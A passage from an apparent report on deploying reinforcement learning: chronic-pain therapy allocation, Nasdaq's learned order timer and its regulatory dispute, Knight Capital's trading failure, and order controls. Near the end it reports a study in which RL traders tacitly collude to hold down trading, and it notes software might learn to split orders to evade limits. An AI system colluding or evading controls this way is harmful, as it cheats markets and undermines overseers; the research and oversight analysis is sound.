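Non-inferiority does not show that either treatment is better than no treatment. A service that is 0.62 points worse than the standard course keeps most of the benefit if the standard course lowers disability by 3 points compared with usual care, but it may be useless if the reduction is only 0.5 points. Evidence on CBT for chronic pain is mixed. In RESOLVE, a trial with 2,331 patients, pain fell by at least 30% in 32% of those with a health coach, 27% of those who used an online course and 21% of those with usual care, according to epocrates' *Telehealth and online CBT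 improved outcomes in chronic pain* (2025). But in wHOPE, a trial with 764 veterans, group CBT showed no statistically significant advantage over usual care on the main outcome. The usual-care group had only 82 patients, as *The Veteran Affairs' Whole Health Approach for Chronic Pain Management* (2026) reports, so wHOPE could have missed a modest benefit.

Dropout also complicates the comparison. When many patients miss sessions, two treatments tend to look more alike, which makes non-inferiority easier to show. The protocol therefore planned a second analysis of patients who had followed their assigned treatment. The completion rates are not quite comparable, since an automated call is easier to finish than a 45-minute conversation. Patients also knew which treatment they had, which could have influenced their answers about pain and disability.

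The saving in therapist time is the clearest result. The researchers calculated from the mix of sessions that the RL service needed 30% of the therapist time that weekly 45-minute calls would take, or 135 minutes per patient instead of 450 over a full course. University of Michigan's *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids* says only that the service used less than half the therapist time. The two figures may differ because patients in the standard group often missed calls, so their therapists spent less than 450 minutes on them. A calculation from session lengths may also leave out the time therapists spent reading reports and recording feedback. Either saving is consistent with the team's simulations before the trial, which predicted 93% of the benefit for 44% of the time.

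### Whether the learning adds anything

The two groups differed in more than the software's decisions. Only the RL group had daily calls, which may have reminded patients to walk and practise, and only that group could get automated sessions. A fixed timetable could have provided both. For example, long calls in weeks 1, 4 and 7 and automated calls in the other seven weeks would also take 135 minutes of therapist calls. The trial did not test a timetable like this, so its results cannot show that the software's decisions were better.

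Gajane and colleagues report that patients' outcomes improved on average as the system gained experience. The system's learning could explain this improvement, but so could therapists gaining experience during the trial or differences between earlier and later patients.

Two trials without RL suggest that automated sessions could explain much of the success. In *Interactive Voice Response–Based Self-management for Chronic Back Pain* (Heapy, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), CBT by automated phone call was not inferior to CBT in person, and fewer patients dropped out. ReachMD's *Self-Directed CBT-CP Outperformed Clinician-Delivered CBT in VHA Trial* (2026) describes a larger 2026 trial with 764 veterans. Half followed an 11-week course by themselves, with weekly recorded feedback from a coach, and the other half had 4 to 11 weekly sessions with a clinician.

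After four months, pain interfered less with patients' lives in the self-directed group (5.26 on a scale of 0 to 10) than in the clinician group (6.23). This difference is roughly the smallest that matters clinically, and it persisted at 12 months. The size of the benefit is less certain because outcome data were missing for 24% of patients at four months. Even so, a fixed programme of recorded feedback did better than clinicians' sessions under ordinary conditions. A future trial of RL for allocating therapists' time therefore needs to compare RL with this kind of programme as well as with weekly calls.

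In RESOLVE, about five more patients in 100 improved with a coach than with the online course. If software could identify those patients early, it could reserve coaches for them and save most of the coaches' time, which is one reason to keep trying. RESOLVE did not test whether anyone can identify them.

REINFORCE, a trial of text messages about taking medication, leaves the same question open. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people with type 2 diabetes electronic pill bottles that recorded when they took their medication. For 29 of them, RL software chose the features of a daily text message, such as whether it mentioned loved ones, warned of the consequences of missed pills or reported how often the patient had taken them that week. The reward was the share of the previous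 day's doses taken. The other 31 people received no messages except reminders to connect their pill bottles.

Over six months, average adherence was 74.3% with the messages and 67.7% without them, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as education and number of medicines, the estimate rose to 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). A rough calculation without the adjustment gives an interval from about −9 to 22 points, so the evidence of a benefit depends on the adjustment.

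Lauffenburger and colleagues also argue that the software learned to send more effective messages, because its five message features explained a growing share of the daily variation in adherence. But these features could predict adherence without improving it. Adherence was 91% on days when a message reported the patient's recent pill-taking, compared with 76% to 81% for other features. The software may have sent these reports to people who were already taking their pills.

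The researchers deliberately left out a group with generic messages, and they acknowledge that the trial therefore cannot measure the benefit of personalisation. They cite an earlier trial in which RL messages led to more physical activity than non-personalised ones. That trial had only 27 patients, and the non-personalised messages were sent weekly, so a difference in frequency could explain part of the result.

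The DIAMANTE trial has a better design for this purpose. According to *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, it randomly assigned people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to receive a weekly message about mood, daily messages chosen at random, or daily messages chosen by RL. Comparing daily steps in the two daily-message groups isolates the effect of the software's choices, because the groups differ only in how their messages are chosen. A pain trial could do the same by giving a second group the same number of long, short and automated sessions in random order.

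### Whether human contact makes care safer

With fewer conversations, a therapist has fewer chances to hear that a patient feels suicidal or has symptoms of a new illness. The pain trial cannot show whether this matters. Healio's summary of the results gives no count of adverse events, and a serious event that affects one patient in 200 could easily not occur in a group of 168. ReachMD notes that the abstract of the 2026 trial of self-directed CBT reports no safety outcomes either.

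Suicidal thoughts were the most common adverse event in wHOPE, at similar rates in all groups, according to ReachMD. A service that accepted the patients excluded from the pain trial would presumably see suicidal thoughts more often. Gajane and colleagues suggest that future software should hand a decision to a human expert when its choice seems unsafe. That would help only if the software's inputs included the warning sign, and mood was not one of the inputs.

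To test the value of human contact, a trial would need a comparison group without therapists. These patients would get the same daily calls, coping skills and learning software, but automated sessions of equal length would replace the therapists' calls, and no therapist would read the reports or record feedback. For ethical reasons, an independent emergency team would have to watch over both groups. The trial would record how often that team had to act, how long each warning sign had gone unnoticed, and any hospital admissions or other serious harms. In a third group, therapists could read the reports but call only when they saw a danger, which would separate the benefit of monitoring from that of conversation.

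Such a trial would have to be large, as with collisions and the meal cart's filter. Detecting a fall in serious events from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 patients in each group, making each group more than eight times the size of the whole pain trial. A hospital could start with a cheaper test by adding invented patients with worsening reports to the therapists' weekly lists and counting how many the therapists notice.

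## Nasdaq's learned order timer

In spring 2024, the Nasdaq stock exchange introduced RL software that makes a decision every 30 seconds for each of several thousand stocks, whereas the software in the pain trial made one decision per patient each week. Nasdaq's software sets how many milliseconds certain orders must wait before they can trade. Nobody could approve so many decisions one by one, so Nasdaq and its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), relied on narrow limits on the software and rules for changing it. Simulations had predicted that investors would complete more of their trades, but Nasdaq's first monthly figures after the launch suggested that they completed fewer.

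### Why an order would wait

A stock's best bid is the highest price a buyer is offering, and its best offer is the lowest price a seller will accept. If these are $10.00 and $10.02, the midpoint is $10.01. A buyer who trades at the midpoint pays a cent less per share than the best offer, and the seller gets a cent more than the best bid.

A faster trader may detect that the price is about to fall and sell to a slow investor, such as a pension fund, just before it does. In 2018, Nasdaq introduced the Midpoint Extended Life Order (M-ELO) to protect such investors. Other traders can't see the order. It trades at the midpoint, only after a set wait and only with orders that have also waited, so it is of little use to a trader who hopes to profit from a price change in the next instant.

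Two measures show how well the order works. The fill rate is the fraction of an order that trades, so an order for 1,000 shares that buys 500 has a fill rate of 50%. The mark-out compares the price of a trade with the market price a set time later. If the fund buys at $10.01 and the midpoint has fallen to $10.00 by then, its mark-out is a loss of one cent per share, or about 10 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The seller's mark-out is a gain of the same size.

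A longer wait gives more protection against bad mark-outs, but the investor may miss trades in the meantime. Nasdaq first set the wait at half a second, then cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020. It had studied past trades and found that the shorter wait would worsen mark-outs by an average of 0.1 basis points, or 10 cents on a $10,000 trade, which it called immaterial.

Some clients found even 10 milliseconds too long at times. A shorter fixed wait would suit a calm market but give too little protection in a volatile one, so Nasdaq developed Dynamic M-ELO, which varies the wait.

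### How the model chooses the wait

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023) contains Nasdaq's description of the model and the regulator's reasons for approving it. Every stock starts the trading day with a wait of 1.25 milliseconds. Every 30 seconds, the model processes 142 data elements for the stock and selects one of five actions: leave the wait unchanged, or raise or lower it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds.

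The data elements describe recent prices, trades and M-ELO orders. The model tends to lengthen the wait when prices vary more, when the gap between the best bid and offer widens, or when more firms place M-ELO sell orders. It tends to shorten the wait when trades get larger or more M-ELO buy orders are waiting. Nasdaq's developers thought the ideal system would adjust with every incoming order but judged this too difficult at the speed an exchange requires.

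The model is based on an algorithm called a Double Deep Q-Network. A neural network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the discounted future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. In the standard version, training moves this estimate towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q_2\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'}Q_1(s',a')\big),$$

where *r* is the reward just received and *s′* the next state. The current network, *Q*<sub>1</sub>, picks the best next action, and an older copy, *Q*<sub>2</sub>, estimates what that action is worth. A single network doing both jobs would tend to pick whichever action it had overrated and then believe its own estimate. If *Q*<sub>1</sub> rates a shorter wait at 8 and *Q*<sub>2</sub> rates it at 5, the target uses 5.

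The reward favoured higher fill rates and better mark-outs than those in a simulation of past trading. Nasdaq built the simulation from orders in the first quarter of 2022 for 380 of the 6,257 stocks that traded with M-ELO. Those 380 stocks accounted for about 67% of M-ELO volume.

The recorded orders had all waited 10 milliseconds, so the simulator had to estimate what would have happened with shorter waits. Offline learning from hospital records has the same problem. A simulator can replay old orders with a new timer, but the recordings don't show which orders investors would have sent if they had known the wait was shorter.

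A change in the wait time also applies to orders already waiting. If an order has waited 1 millisecond of a required 2 when the model cuts the wait to 1.5, it becomes eligible to trade after another 0.5 milliseconds. Without this rule, a newer order with a shorter wait could overtake it.

### The limits on the timer

The model controls the wait only in normal conditions, and only within a fixed range:

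| Situation | Wait |
|---|---|
| Normal trading | 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds |
| Extraordinary instability in the stock's price | 12 milliseconds, for at least 750 milliseconds |
| No signal from the model at a decision point | 12 milliseconds, until a decision point at which the signal returns |
| Trading resumes after a halt | 12 milliseconds, until the next decision point |

These are hard constraints because no output of the neural network can produce a wait of 0.1 or 40 milliseconds. The small steps also prevent abrupt changes, since going from the shortest normal wait to the longest takes at least five decisions, with two minutes between the first and the last.

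That is too slow for a sudden price swing, so a separate rule handles instability without the neural network. Whenever the best bid or offer changes, the system compares the highest and lowest midpoints from the previous three seconds. If they differ by more than the stock's threshold, the wait immediately rises to 12 milliseconds. The system sets each threshold so that the stock would have counted as unstable for as close as possible to 1% of the previous trading day, or about four minutes.

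In the order's example, the wait is 1.5 milliseconds and the threshold is 3 cents. Over the last three seconds, the midpoint has ranged from $10.00 to $10.05, a difference of 5 cents:

| Time since the override began | Event | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 milliseconds | The 5-cent range exceeds the 3-cent threshold | 12 milliseconds, until 750 |
| 5 milliseconds | The best price changes again, and the range is still too wide | 12 milliseconds, now until 755 |
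| Between 5 and 755 milliseconds | Two more price changes, both with a range below 3 cents | 12 milliseconds |
| 755 milliseconds | The period ends without a new trigger | Back to 1.5 milliseconds |

Nasdaq's override resembles the Simplex architecture for aircraft, but a Simplex monitor predicts where the next action would lead, whereas Nasdaq's rule reacts only after prices have moved. An order with a short wait can therefore trade during the first part of a swing. The threshold also depends on the previous day's trading. If a turbulent day set it at 8 cents, the 5-cent swing in the example would not trigger the override.

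The 12-millisecond default is a sensible fallback when the signal is missing. It is slightly longer than the fixed wait investors had used since 2020, so the main harm from a failure is some missed trades.

All of these limits restrict the wait, not its results, so a model that always chose the worst value between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds would comply with every one of them. They also do not cap what an investor can buy or lose, which is handled by controls at brokers and trading firms.

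### Weekly retraining and the people involved

Once a week, outside trading hours, Nasdaq retrains the model on recent data. The new version starts from the existing one and keeps the same inputs and goals, but may weigh the inputs differently. Nasdaq discards the new version if it performs worse. Between retrainings, the same inputs lead to the same decision.

| Change | Who or what makes it | Does the SEC have to approve it first? |
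|---|---|---|
| The wait for one stock, every 30 seconds | The model | No |
| The weight given to each data element, every week | Retraining | No |
| The list of data elements, the range, the size and frequency of changes, the override | Nasdaq's staff | Yes |

Over a full trading day, the model makes 779 decisions per stock, or nearly five million for 6,257 stocks. People cannot review these decisions beforehand. Nasdaq says that staff do review every change suggested by another of its AI programs, which helps choose the prices at which traders can buy and sell options. That program's suggestions can wait for a daily check.

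Nasdaq's developers chose the timer's goals and range, and its staff monitor how traders use the orders, look for manipulation and periodically check whether the model favours some firms over others. The SEC's order does not describe a manual way to turn the model off, though cutting off its signal would presumably set the timer to its 12-millisecond default. It is also unclear whether a person approves each new version. One passage has Nasdaq deciding whether to deploy a retrained model, while another has "the System" making that assessment.

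Nasdaq promised to alert traders before using a new version if it expected fill rates or mark-outs to change by 10% or more in either direction. Smaller changes can add up without an alert. If four versions in a row each filled 9% fewer shares but passed the test because their mark-outs were better, the fill rate would fall by 31% within a month.

Another gap in the weekly test is that it compares each new version only with the existing one, not with the old 10-millisecond timer. Each version could therefore beat the last while all of them did worse than the timer they replaced.

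Nasdaq also keeps a copy of every version of the model and must show them to the SEC on request. To replay a decision, as with Oralytics, a reviewer would need the right copy and the values of the 142 data elements at that moment. Nasdaq has committed to keeping old models but does not mention keeping those values. A separate US system for tracking orders records the terms of each order, which would help a reviewer establish what happened but not why the model chose a particular wait.

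Basar (2024) reports in *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type* that Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, called the system "extremely hard to replicate". The article adds that Nasdaq constantly fine-tunes the data points and their weightings. Nasdaq can freely change the weightings by retraining, but it would need the SEC's approval to change the data points, so the article may be describing retraining loosely.

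### The dispute over transparency

Two critics wrote to the SEC while it was considering the proposal. Joseph Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading wanted Nasdaq to reveal all 142 data elements so that investors could judge how the model works. R. T. Leuchtkafer, who has sent the SEC 12 letters about the timer, argued that the proposal set "a dangerously vague standard" for describing complex orders.

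Nasdaq responded by publishing the full list. Leuchtkafer found it confusing and objected to unexplained terms such as "synthetic mark-out", so Nasdaq added definitions. It also supplied a white paper by its AI team, which contained formulas, an outline of the training program and a study of how each data element affected the results. Leuchtkafer replied that most market participants would not understand the white paper and that it could not replace an explanation in plain English.

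The legal argument was about discretion, because US rules say an exchange must bring orders together by "established, non-discretionary methods", whereas a broker may use judgement on a client's behalf. Leuchtkafer pointed out that Dynamic M-ELO could give the same order a different wait in August than in May, even in identical market conditions, because it was retrained in between. IEX, a rival exchange, also uses a formula to protect orders from unfavourable price changes, but its rulebook sets out the formula in detail.

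In an amendment the SEC published in April 2023, Nasdaq argued that the timer would follow rules and goals disclosed in advance and would not exercise discretion. Nasdaq later added that exchanges already use random timers to decide between some orders that arrive at almost the same time, and that nobody considers them brokers for doing so.

The SEC agreed with critics that the model was too complex for its full details to be easy to understand, and that even Nasdaq would find it immensely difficult to predict an exact wait. It approved the timer anyway, because investors could know when the wait might change, by how much and within what range, as well as the model's goals and inputs. On discretion, it reasoned that Nasdaq fixes the method before each trading day and that the software can't depart from it. The SEC's finding that the timer protects investors relies particularly on the fixed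 numerical limits, which apply however the model weighs its data.

The argument is a good one about the wait itself, because an investor doesn't need to understand a neural network to know that an order will become eligible to trade within 12 milliseconds, as long as trading continues and the price stays within the investor's limit. It is much weaker on whether the wait is well chosen. The SEC relied on Nasdaq's simulations for that and described no test of the model by its own staff. In 2017, a federal appeals court criticised the SEC in another case for accepting a regulated body's analysis without critically reviewing it or doing its own.

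To assess fairness, Nasdaq first checked the firms responsible for more than 95% of M-ELO activity and found that all of them would have had better fill rates and mark-outs. When Leuchtkafer objected that the other firms had been left out, Nasdaq checked those too and reported the same or better fill rates for each. Outsiders cannot verify these results because the SEC's approval order gives no figures for individual firms or types of firm.

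Addressing the risk of manipulation, Nasdaq said that the model responds to market-wide conditions, not to participants' M-ELO activity in a particular stock. This is hard to reconcile with the model's listed inputs, which include the number of participants placing M-ELO sell orders. One firm has little influence on such figures in a heavily traded stock, but it could change them considerably in a stock that only two firms trade with M-ELO.

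The SEC thought manipulation was unlikely to be profitable, partly because M-ELO trades in July 2023 averaged about $625 million a day, or 0.12% of the US stock market. Manipulating a wait of a few milliseconds may bring little profit, but the total across all stocks does not measure how much influence one firm has in a rarely traded stock.

### What the simulations predicted

In the simulations, Dynamic M-ELO increased fill rates by 20.3% and reduced adverse mark-outs by 11.4% compared with the 10-millisecond timer, both weighted by volume. Nasdaq publicised these results as a combined improvement of more than 30% (Markets Media, *Nasdaq's AI Order Type Approved by SEC*). That figure is the sum of the two percentages, 31.7%. The sum does not measure an investor's benefit, because fill rates describe how many shares trade and mark-outs describe how prices move afterwards.

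The simulations also don't show how much of the gain came from learning. The longest normal wait under the new system is a quarter of the old wait, so orders would become eligible sooner even if the model chose badly. Nasdaq tested a timer that picked waits at random, and by Leuchtkafer's reading of the results, it raised fill rates by roughly 22%. That is slightly more than the trained model's 20.3%, although Nasdaq may not have calculated the two figures exactly the same way.

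A shorter wait may therefore explain the whole predicted rise in fill rates. The model could still have improved mark-outs by choosing when to use the shorter waits. To find out, Nasdaq would need to compare the model with the random timer on both fill rates and mark-outs, as the DIAMANTE trial compares learned messages with random ones.

### What happened after the launch

Nasdaq began introducing the new timer in April 2024 and finished by mid-May. On 18 June, Leuchtkafer wrote to the SEC again, comparing Nasdaq's monthly figures for May with those for March, the last full month of the old timer. The fill rate was lower for every order size:

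| Shares in the order | Fill rate, March 2024 | Fill rate, May 2024 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 86.0% | 80.0% | −7.0% |
| 101–250 | 70.6% | 65.3% | −7.5% |
| 251–500 | 62.6% | 59.5% | −5.0% |
| 501–1,000 | 51.2% | 47.1% | −8.0% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 41.3% | 36.5% | −11.6% |
| 2,001–5,000 | 26.3% | 24.5% | −6.8% |
| More than 5,000 | 10.9% | 10.3% | −5.5% |

The fill rate for orders of 1,001 to 2,000 shares fell to 36.5%, whereas the simulated gain of 20.3% would have raised it to about 50%.

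Mark-outs improved for trades of up to 100 shares, stayed the same for trades of 601 to 1,000, and got worse in the other six size groups. They worsened by 0.1 basis points in four of those six and by 0.2 in the other two, assuming Nasdaq's report uses that unit. Nasdaq had called a difference of 0.1 immaterial in 2020, and because the report rounds to one decimal place, the true change in those four groups could be close to zero.

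Leuchtkafer estimated that the worse mark-outs added up to about $1.2 million in May, which looks too high. At the July 2023 volume of $625 million a day, a worsening of 0.2 basis points on every M-ELO trade would total about $275,000 over the 22 trading days in May. Reaching $1.2 million would take more than four times that volume. The figures also cover only the passive side of each trade, meaning the order that was already available when the other arrived. The other side, often another M-ELO user, gained whatever the passive side lost.

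### Whether the new timer caused the fall

The lower fill rates are harder to dismiss. Volatility is an unlikely explanation, because Leuchtkafer found that the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, ranged from 12.4 to 16.0 in March and from 11.9 to 16.2 in May. Fill rates in May were also lower than in February for every order size. However, Leuchtkafer did not have a complete set of earlier reports, and the seven order sizes are not independent tests, because one change in the market could have affected them all.

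A change in the orders themselves could also lower the average. Nasdaq expected shorter waits to attract new orders, and these may have been harder to fill. In the following invented example, the new timer raises fill rates by a tenth in both busy and quiet stocks, but investors start using it more in quiet ones:

| | Share of orders before | Fill rate before | Share of orders after | Fill rate after |
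|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy stocks | 80% | 60% | 60% | 66% |
| Quiet stocks | 20% | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| All stocks | 100% | 52% | 100% | 48.4% |

The overall fill rate can fall even if every kind of order does better. Nasdaq's monthly figures group orders by size but not by stock, so they can't rule this out. Some stocks also still used the old timer in early May. If the May figures include those orders, they partly hide the effect of the new timer.

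Basar reports that Friedman gave investors a very different account in July 2024, saying that volumes had increased by 20% and fill rates had improved by 20%. The article does not give the period or the basis for comparison. The rise in volume supports the idea that investors had changed how they used the order. If they switched to smaller orders, which fill more easily, the overall fill rate could rise even while the rate for every order size fell. But Friedman also said that the order gives a higher fill rate "in size", meaning for large orders, and the May figures show the opposite.

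Nasdaq changed the definitions behind its statistics in October 2024, so a rise or fall across that month may reflect only the new definitions. The change does not affect Leuchtkafer's comparison of March and May 2024, which both came before it. To compare months after the change with the old timer, Nasdaq would have to recalculate the March figures using the new definitions.

Nasdaq could settle much of the dispute with data it already has. It introduced the timer in stages, so it could compare stocks that switched early with similar stocks that had not yet switched, over the same weeks. A stronger test would randomly assign stocks, for a few weeks, to the learned timer, the old 10-millisecond wait or a short fixed wait. Comparing the learned timer with the short fixed wait would show whether learning adds anything, but Nasdaq would need the SEC's approval to use either fixed wait.

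The public evidence so far contradicts the claim that investors would clearly see fill rates rise by a fifth, but it does not show that the learned timer made any particular kind of order worse.

### A timer outside the rules and missing statistics

Leuchtkafer's letter also raised two problems that do not depend on comparing months. Nasdaq said in a notice to traders that some stocks might return to the old 10-millisecond timer between 15 and 31 May 2024 if they were newly listed or had a corporate action such as a share split. The approved rules allowed waits of 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds, or 12 in special cases, but not 10. Leuchtkafer could find no rule or request for approval that covered the exception.

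Nasdaq had a plausible technical reason, since a two-for-one split halves a stock's price overnight and could make the previous day's data misleading for the model. A 10-millisecond wait was also unlikely to hurt anyone, because investors had used it for four years. The notice does not give the number of orders affected. However, the SEC had approved the model, which few people could understand, on the grounds that the timer could not operate outside its stated limits. If Nasdaq can add another value by notice, that assurance depends on Nasdaq's conduct as well as on the software. Nasdaq could instead have used the approved fallback by withholding the model's signal for those stocks, which would have set their wait to 12 milliseconds.

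Nasdaq had promised to publish monthly statistics on how often the model changes the wait for stocks with high, medium and low M-ELO volumes, but Leuchtkafer did not find them in the May report. Without them, investors can't tell whether the timer adapts throughout the day or mostly stays at one value. If the wait seldom changes for rarely traded stocks, for example, a fixed wait might work as well for them.

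The SEC's public comment list includes six more letters from Leuchtkafer after June 2024, the last from January 2025. Nasdaq's latest letter there is dated 6 September 2023, the day before the approval, so the list contains no reply from Nasdaq to the criticism of the timer's performance.

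## Order limits and emergency stops at trading firms

Nasdaq's timer controls only how long an order waits, so the firm that sends the order remains responsible for its size and price. US and EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. Without working checks, a firm can fail, as Knight Capital, a US broker, did in 2012. But limits on large orders cannot prevent RL traders from making excessive profits by trading less than competitors normally would, as they have in simulations.

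### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight's trading made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. The router followed rules that programmers had written and did not use RL. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier:

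| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the router's servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and does not retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code that reuses Power Peg's activation signal, but a technician misses one of the eight servers |
| 1 August 2012, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" |
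| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server sends child orders without stopping |

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight unintentionally ended up with $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions. The failure also affected other investors, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

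### The warnings and limits that failed

Knight's system sent 97 of the error emails before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff saw large positions building up after the open, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount because Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. A separate price cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they all arrived before the market opened.

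Knight also had no procedure for shutting down a faulty router. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

The SEC concluded that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the failure. Comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it would have protected Knight even if nobody had noticed the missed server. The firm had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that system without considering whether others could also send erroneous orders.

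Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under its market access rule, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million in First Ever Market Access Rule*. Knight did not admit or deny the findings.

### What the rules require

The SEC had adopted that rule before the failure, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. A broker must have controls designed to block duplicate orders, orders with an erroneous price or size, and orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit or the firm's own capital limit. It must also keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's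 chief executive had signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC did not accept as equivalent.

The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, goes into more detail. The main requirements in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 19.7.2016* (2016) cover the whole life of a trading algorithm:

| Stage | What the firm must do |
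|---|---|
| Before use | Test the algorithm away from the live market, set limits on what it may trade, and have a designated person authorise it |
| Before each order | Check the price, value, size and number of messages |
| After repeated executions | Disable the system automatically after a set number, until a designated person restarts it |
| During trading | Have staff monitor activity in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem |
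| In an emergency | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Afterwards | Reconcile its records with those of exchanges and brokers, and be able to replay orders and trades |
| Every year | Assess all of these arrangements and test the systems at twice the highest volume of the past six months |

Either the trader in charge of the algorithm or risk staff who do not report to that trader may do the monitoring. For every material software change, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. With this record, an investigator at Knight could have seen who installed the new code, but would still have needed to compare the servers to find the one the technician missed.

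### One order through the checks

As an invented example, suppose that a pension fund asks its broker to buy 100,000 shares at $20.00. The broker's software splits this into child orders of 5,000 shares. The fund has already used $4 million of its $10 million credit limit. The first child order passes every check:

| Check | Limit | First child order |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 3% above the last price of $20.00 | $20.00 |
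| Size | 10,000 shares | 5,000 shares |
| Value | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Messages | 50 a second | 1 |
| Total for the parent order | 100,000 shares | 5,000 shares |
| Fund's credit | $10 million | $4.1 million |

Suppose the software loses count, as Power Peg did, and sends ten child orders a second without stopping. The twentieth order completes the purchase. The twenty-first has a normal price, size and value, but the check on the parent order's total blocks it.

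Without that check, the orders would continue until the sixtieth, when the fund's credit would run out. If they all traded, the fund would own 300,000 shares, three times as many as it wanted. The excess buying would take four seconds, and the EU standard allows up to five seconds for an alert to appear, so an alert could meet the standard and still come too late for a person watching the screen to stop the buying.

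ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, expects firms to check the running total as well as each child order. It distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. A block that a trader can release by clicking a button is soft, even if the firm calls it hard. The EU standard allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional cases, but only after its risk staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

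An emergency stop, or kill switch, cancels orders that have not yet traded, but the fund in the example would still own the 200,000 extra shares. If the broker had to sell them for an average of 10 cents less than they cost, it would lose $20,000. Firms therefore also need a plan for the positions that remain. The EU standard requires such a plan and requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. Stopping is a less complete fallback for a trading firm than for the meal cart, because the value of the firm's positions keeps changing.

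### Software that learns to execute orders

Banks have also applied RL to splitting and timing orders, as in JPMorgan's LOXM and RBC's Aiden. In general, the state could include the shares left to buy, the time left and recent prices. The action is the next child order, and the reward is higher when the client pays less.

The important safety questions for clients are which limits the software cannot change, who can stop it and how often someone has done so. The US and EU rules do not give outsiders the answers. Under the market access rule, for example, a broker keeps a description of its controls in its own records to help examiners check compliance. A bank can therefore document its controls as required without telling clients what the limits are.

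The usual limits protect against a runaway RL system as well as they do against a faulty router, because they check each order regardless of what produced it. They do little to prevent poor decisions. If the software in the example paid an average of 5 cents too much per share, the fund would lose $5,000, but every order would be well within the 3% price limit. Finding such a loss requires comparing the software's prices with those of another execution method on similar orders.

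Software trained with order limits in place may also learn to split a large order into pieces that each pass, because a blocked order earns no reward. ESMA's briefing warns against traders doing this deliberately. A limit on the running total of the pieces prevents this evasion for a single parent order, and limits on the client and the firm cover several parent orders at once.

Retraining a model raises the problem of approval again. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider new tests. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Nasdaq's weekly comparison has this weakness because it compares each version with the previous one.

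### RL traders that learned to hold back

Order limits are designed to prevent trading too much or at the wrong price. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies a different danger, in which several traders keep their profits high by all trading less.

An invented example shows the incentive. Two traders know that an asset is worth $13. Its price starts at $10 and rises by one cent for every share they buy, and both pay the final price:

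| Shares bought by A and B | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | $12.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 75 and 75 | $11.50 | $112.50 | $112.50 |
| 100 and 75 | $11.75 | $125.00 | $93.75 |

Both traders do better by buying 75 shares each, but either can gain $12.50 in a single round by buying 100. Competition normally pushes them back to the top row. They can stay in the middle row if each answers the other's extra buying by also buying 100 shares for a while. Two rounds of this cost the trader who first bought extra $25, twice the gain.

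In the researchers' simulated market, two or more informed traders know the exact value of each round's new asset. Other participants include noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but not to news about the asset's value. A market maker sees the total orders and sets the price to limit both pricing errors and the cost of holding shares.

Each informed trader is a separate program that uses Q-learning, a simpler relative of the method in Nasdaq's timer. It keeps a table of estimated values, *Q*, for every combination of state and action. The state consists of the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. After each round, the program updates one entry:

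$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Here *r* is the trading profit, *s′* is the next state and α sets how much weight the latest result gets. Each program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, and does so less often over time. The programs cannot communicate, and each is trained only to maximize its own profit.

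Even so, the programs earned more than they would have under competition, across a wide range of market conditions and learning settings. The greater their excess profits, the harder it became to trade without moving the price, and the less accurately prices reflected the assets' value.

### Two ways of reaching the same result

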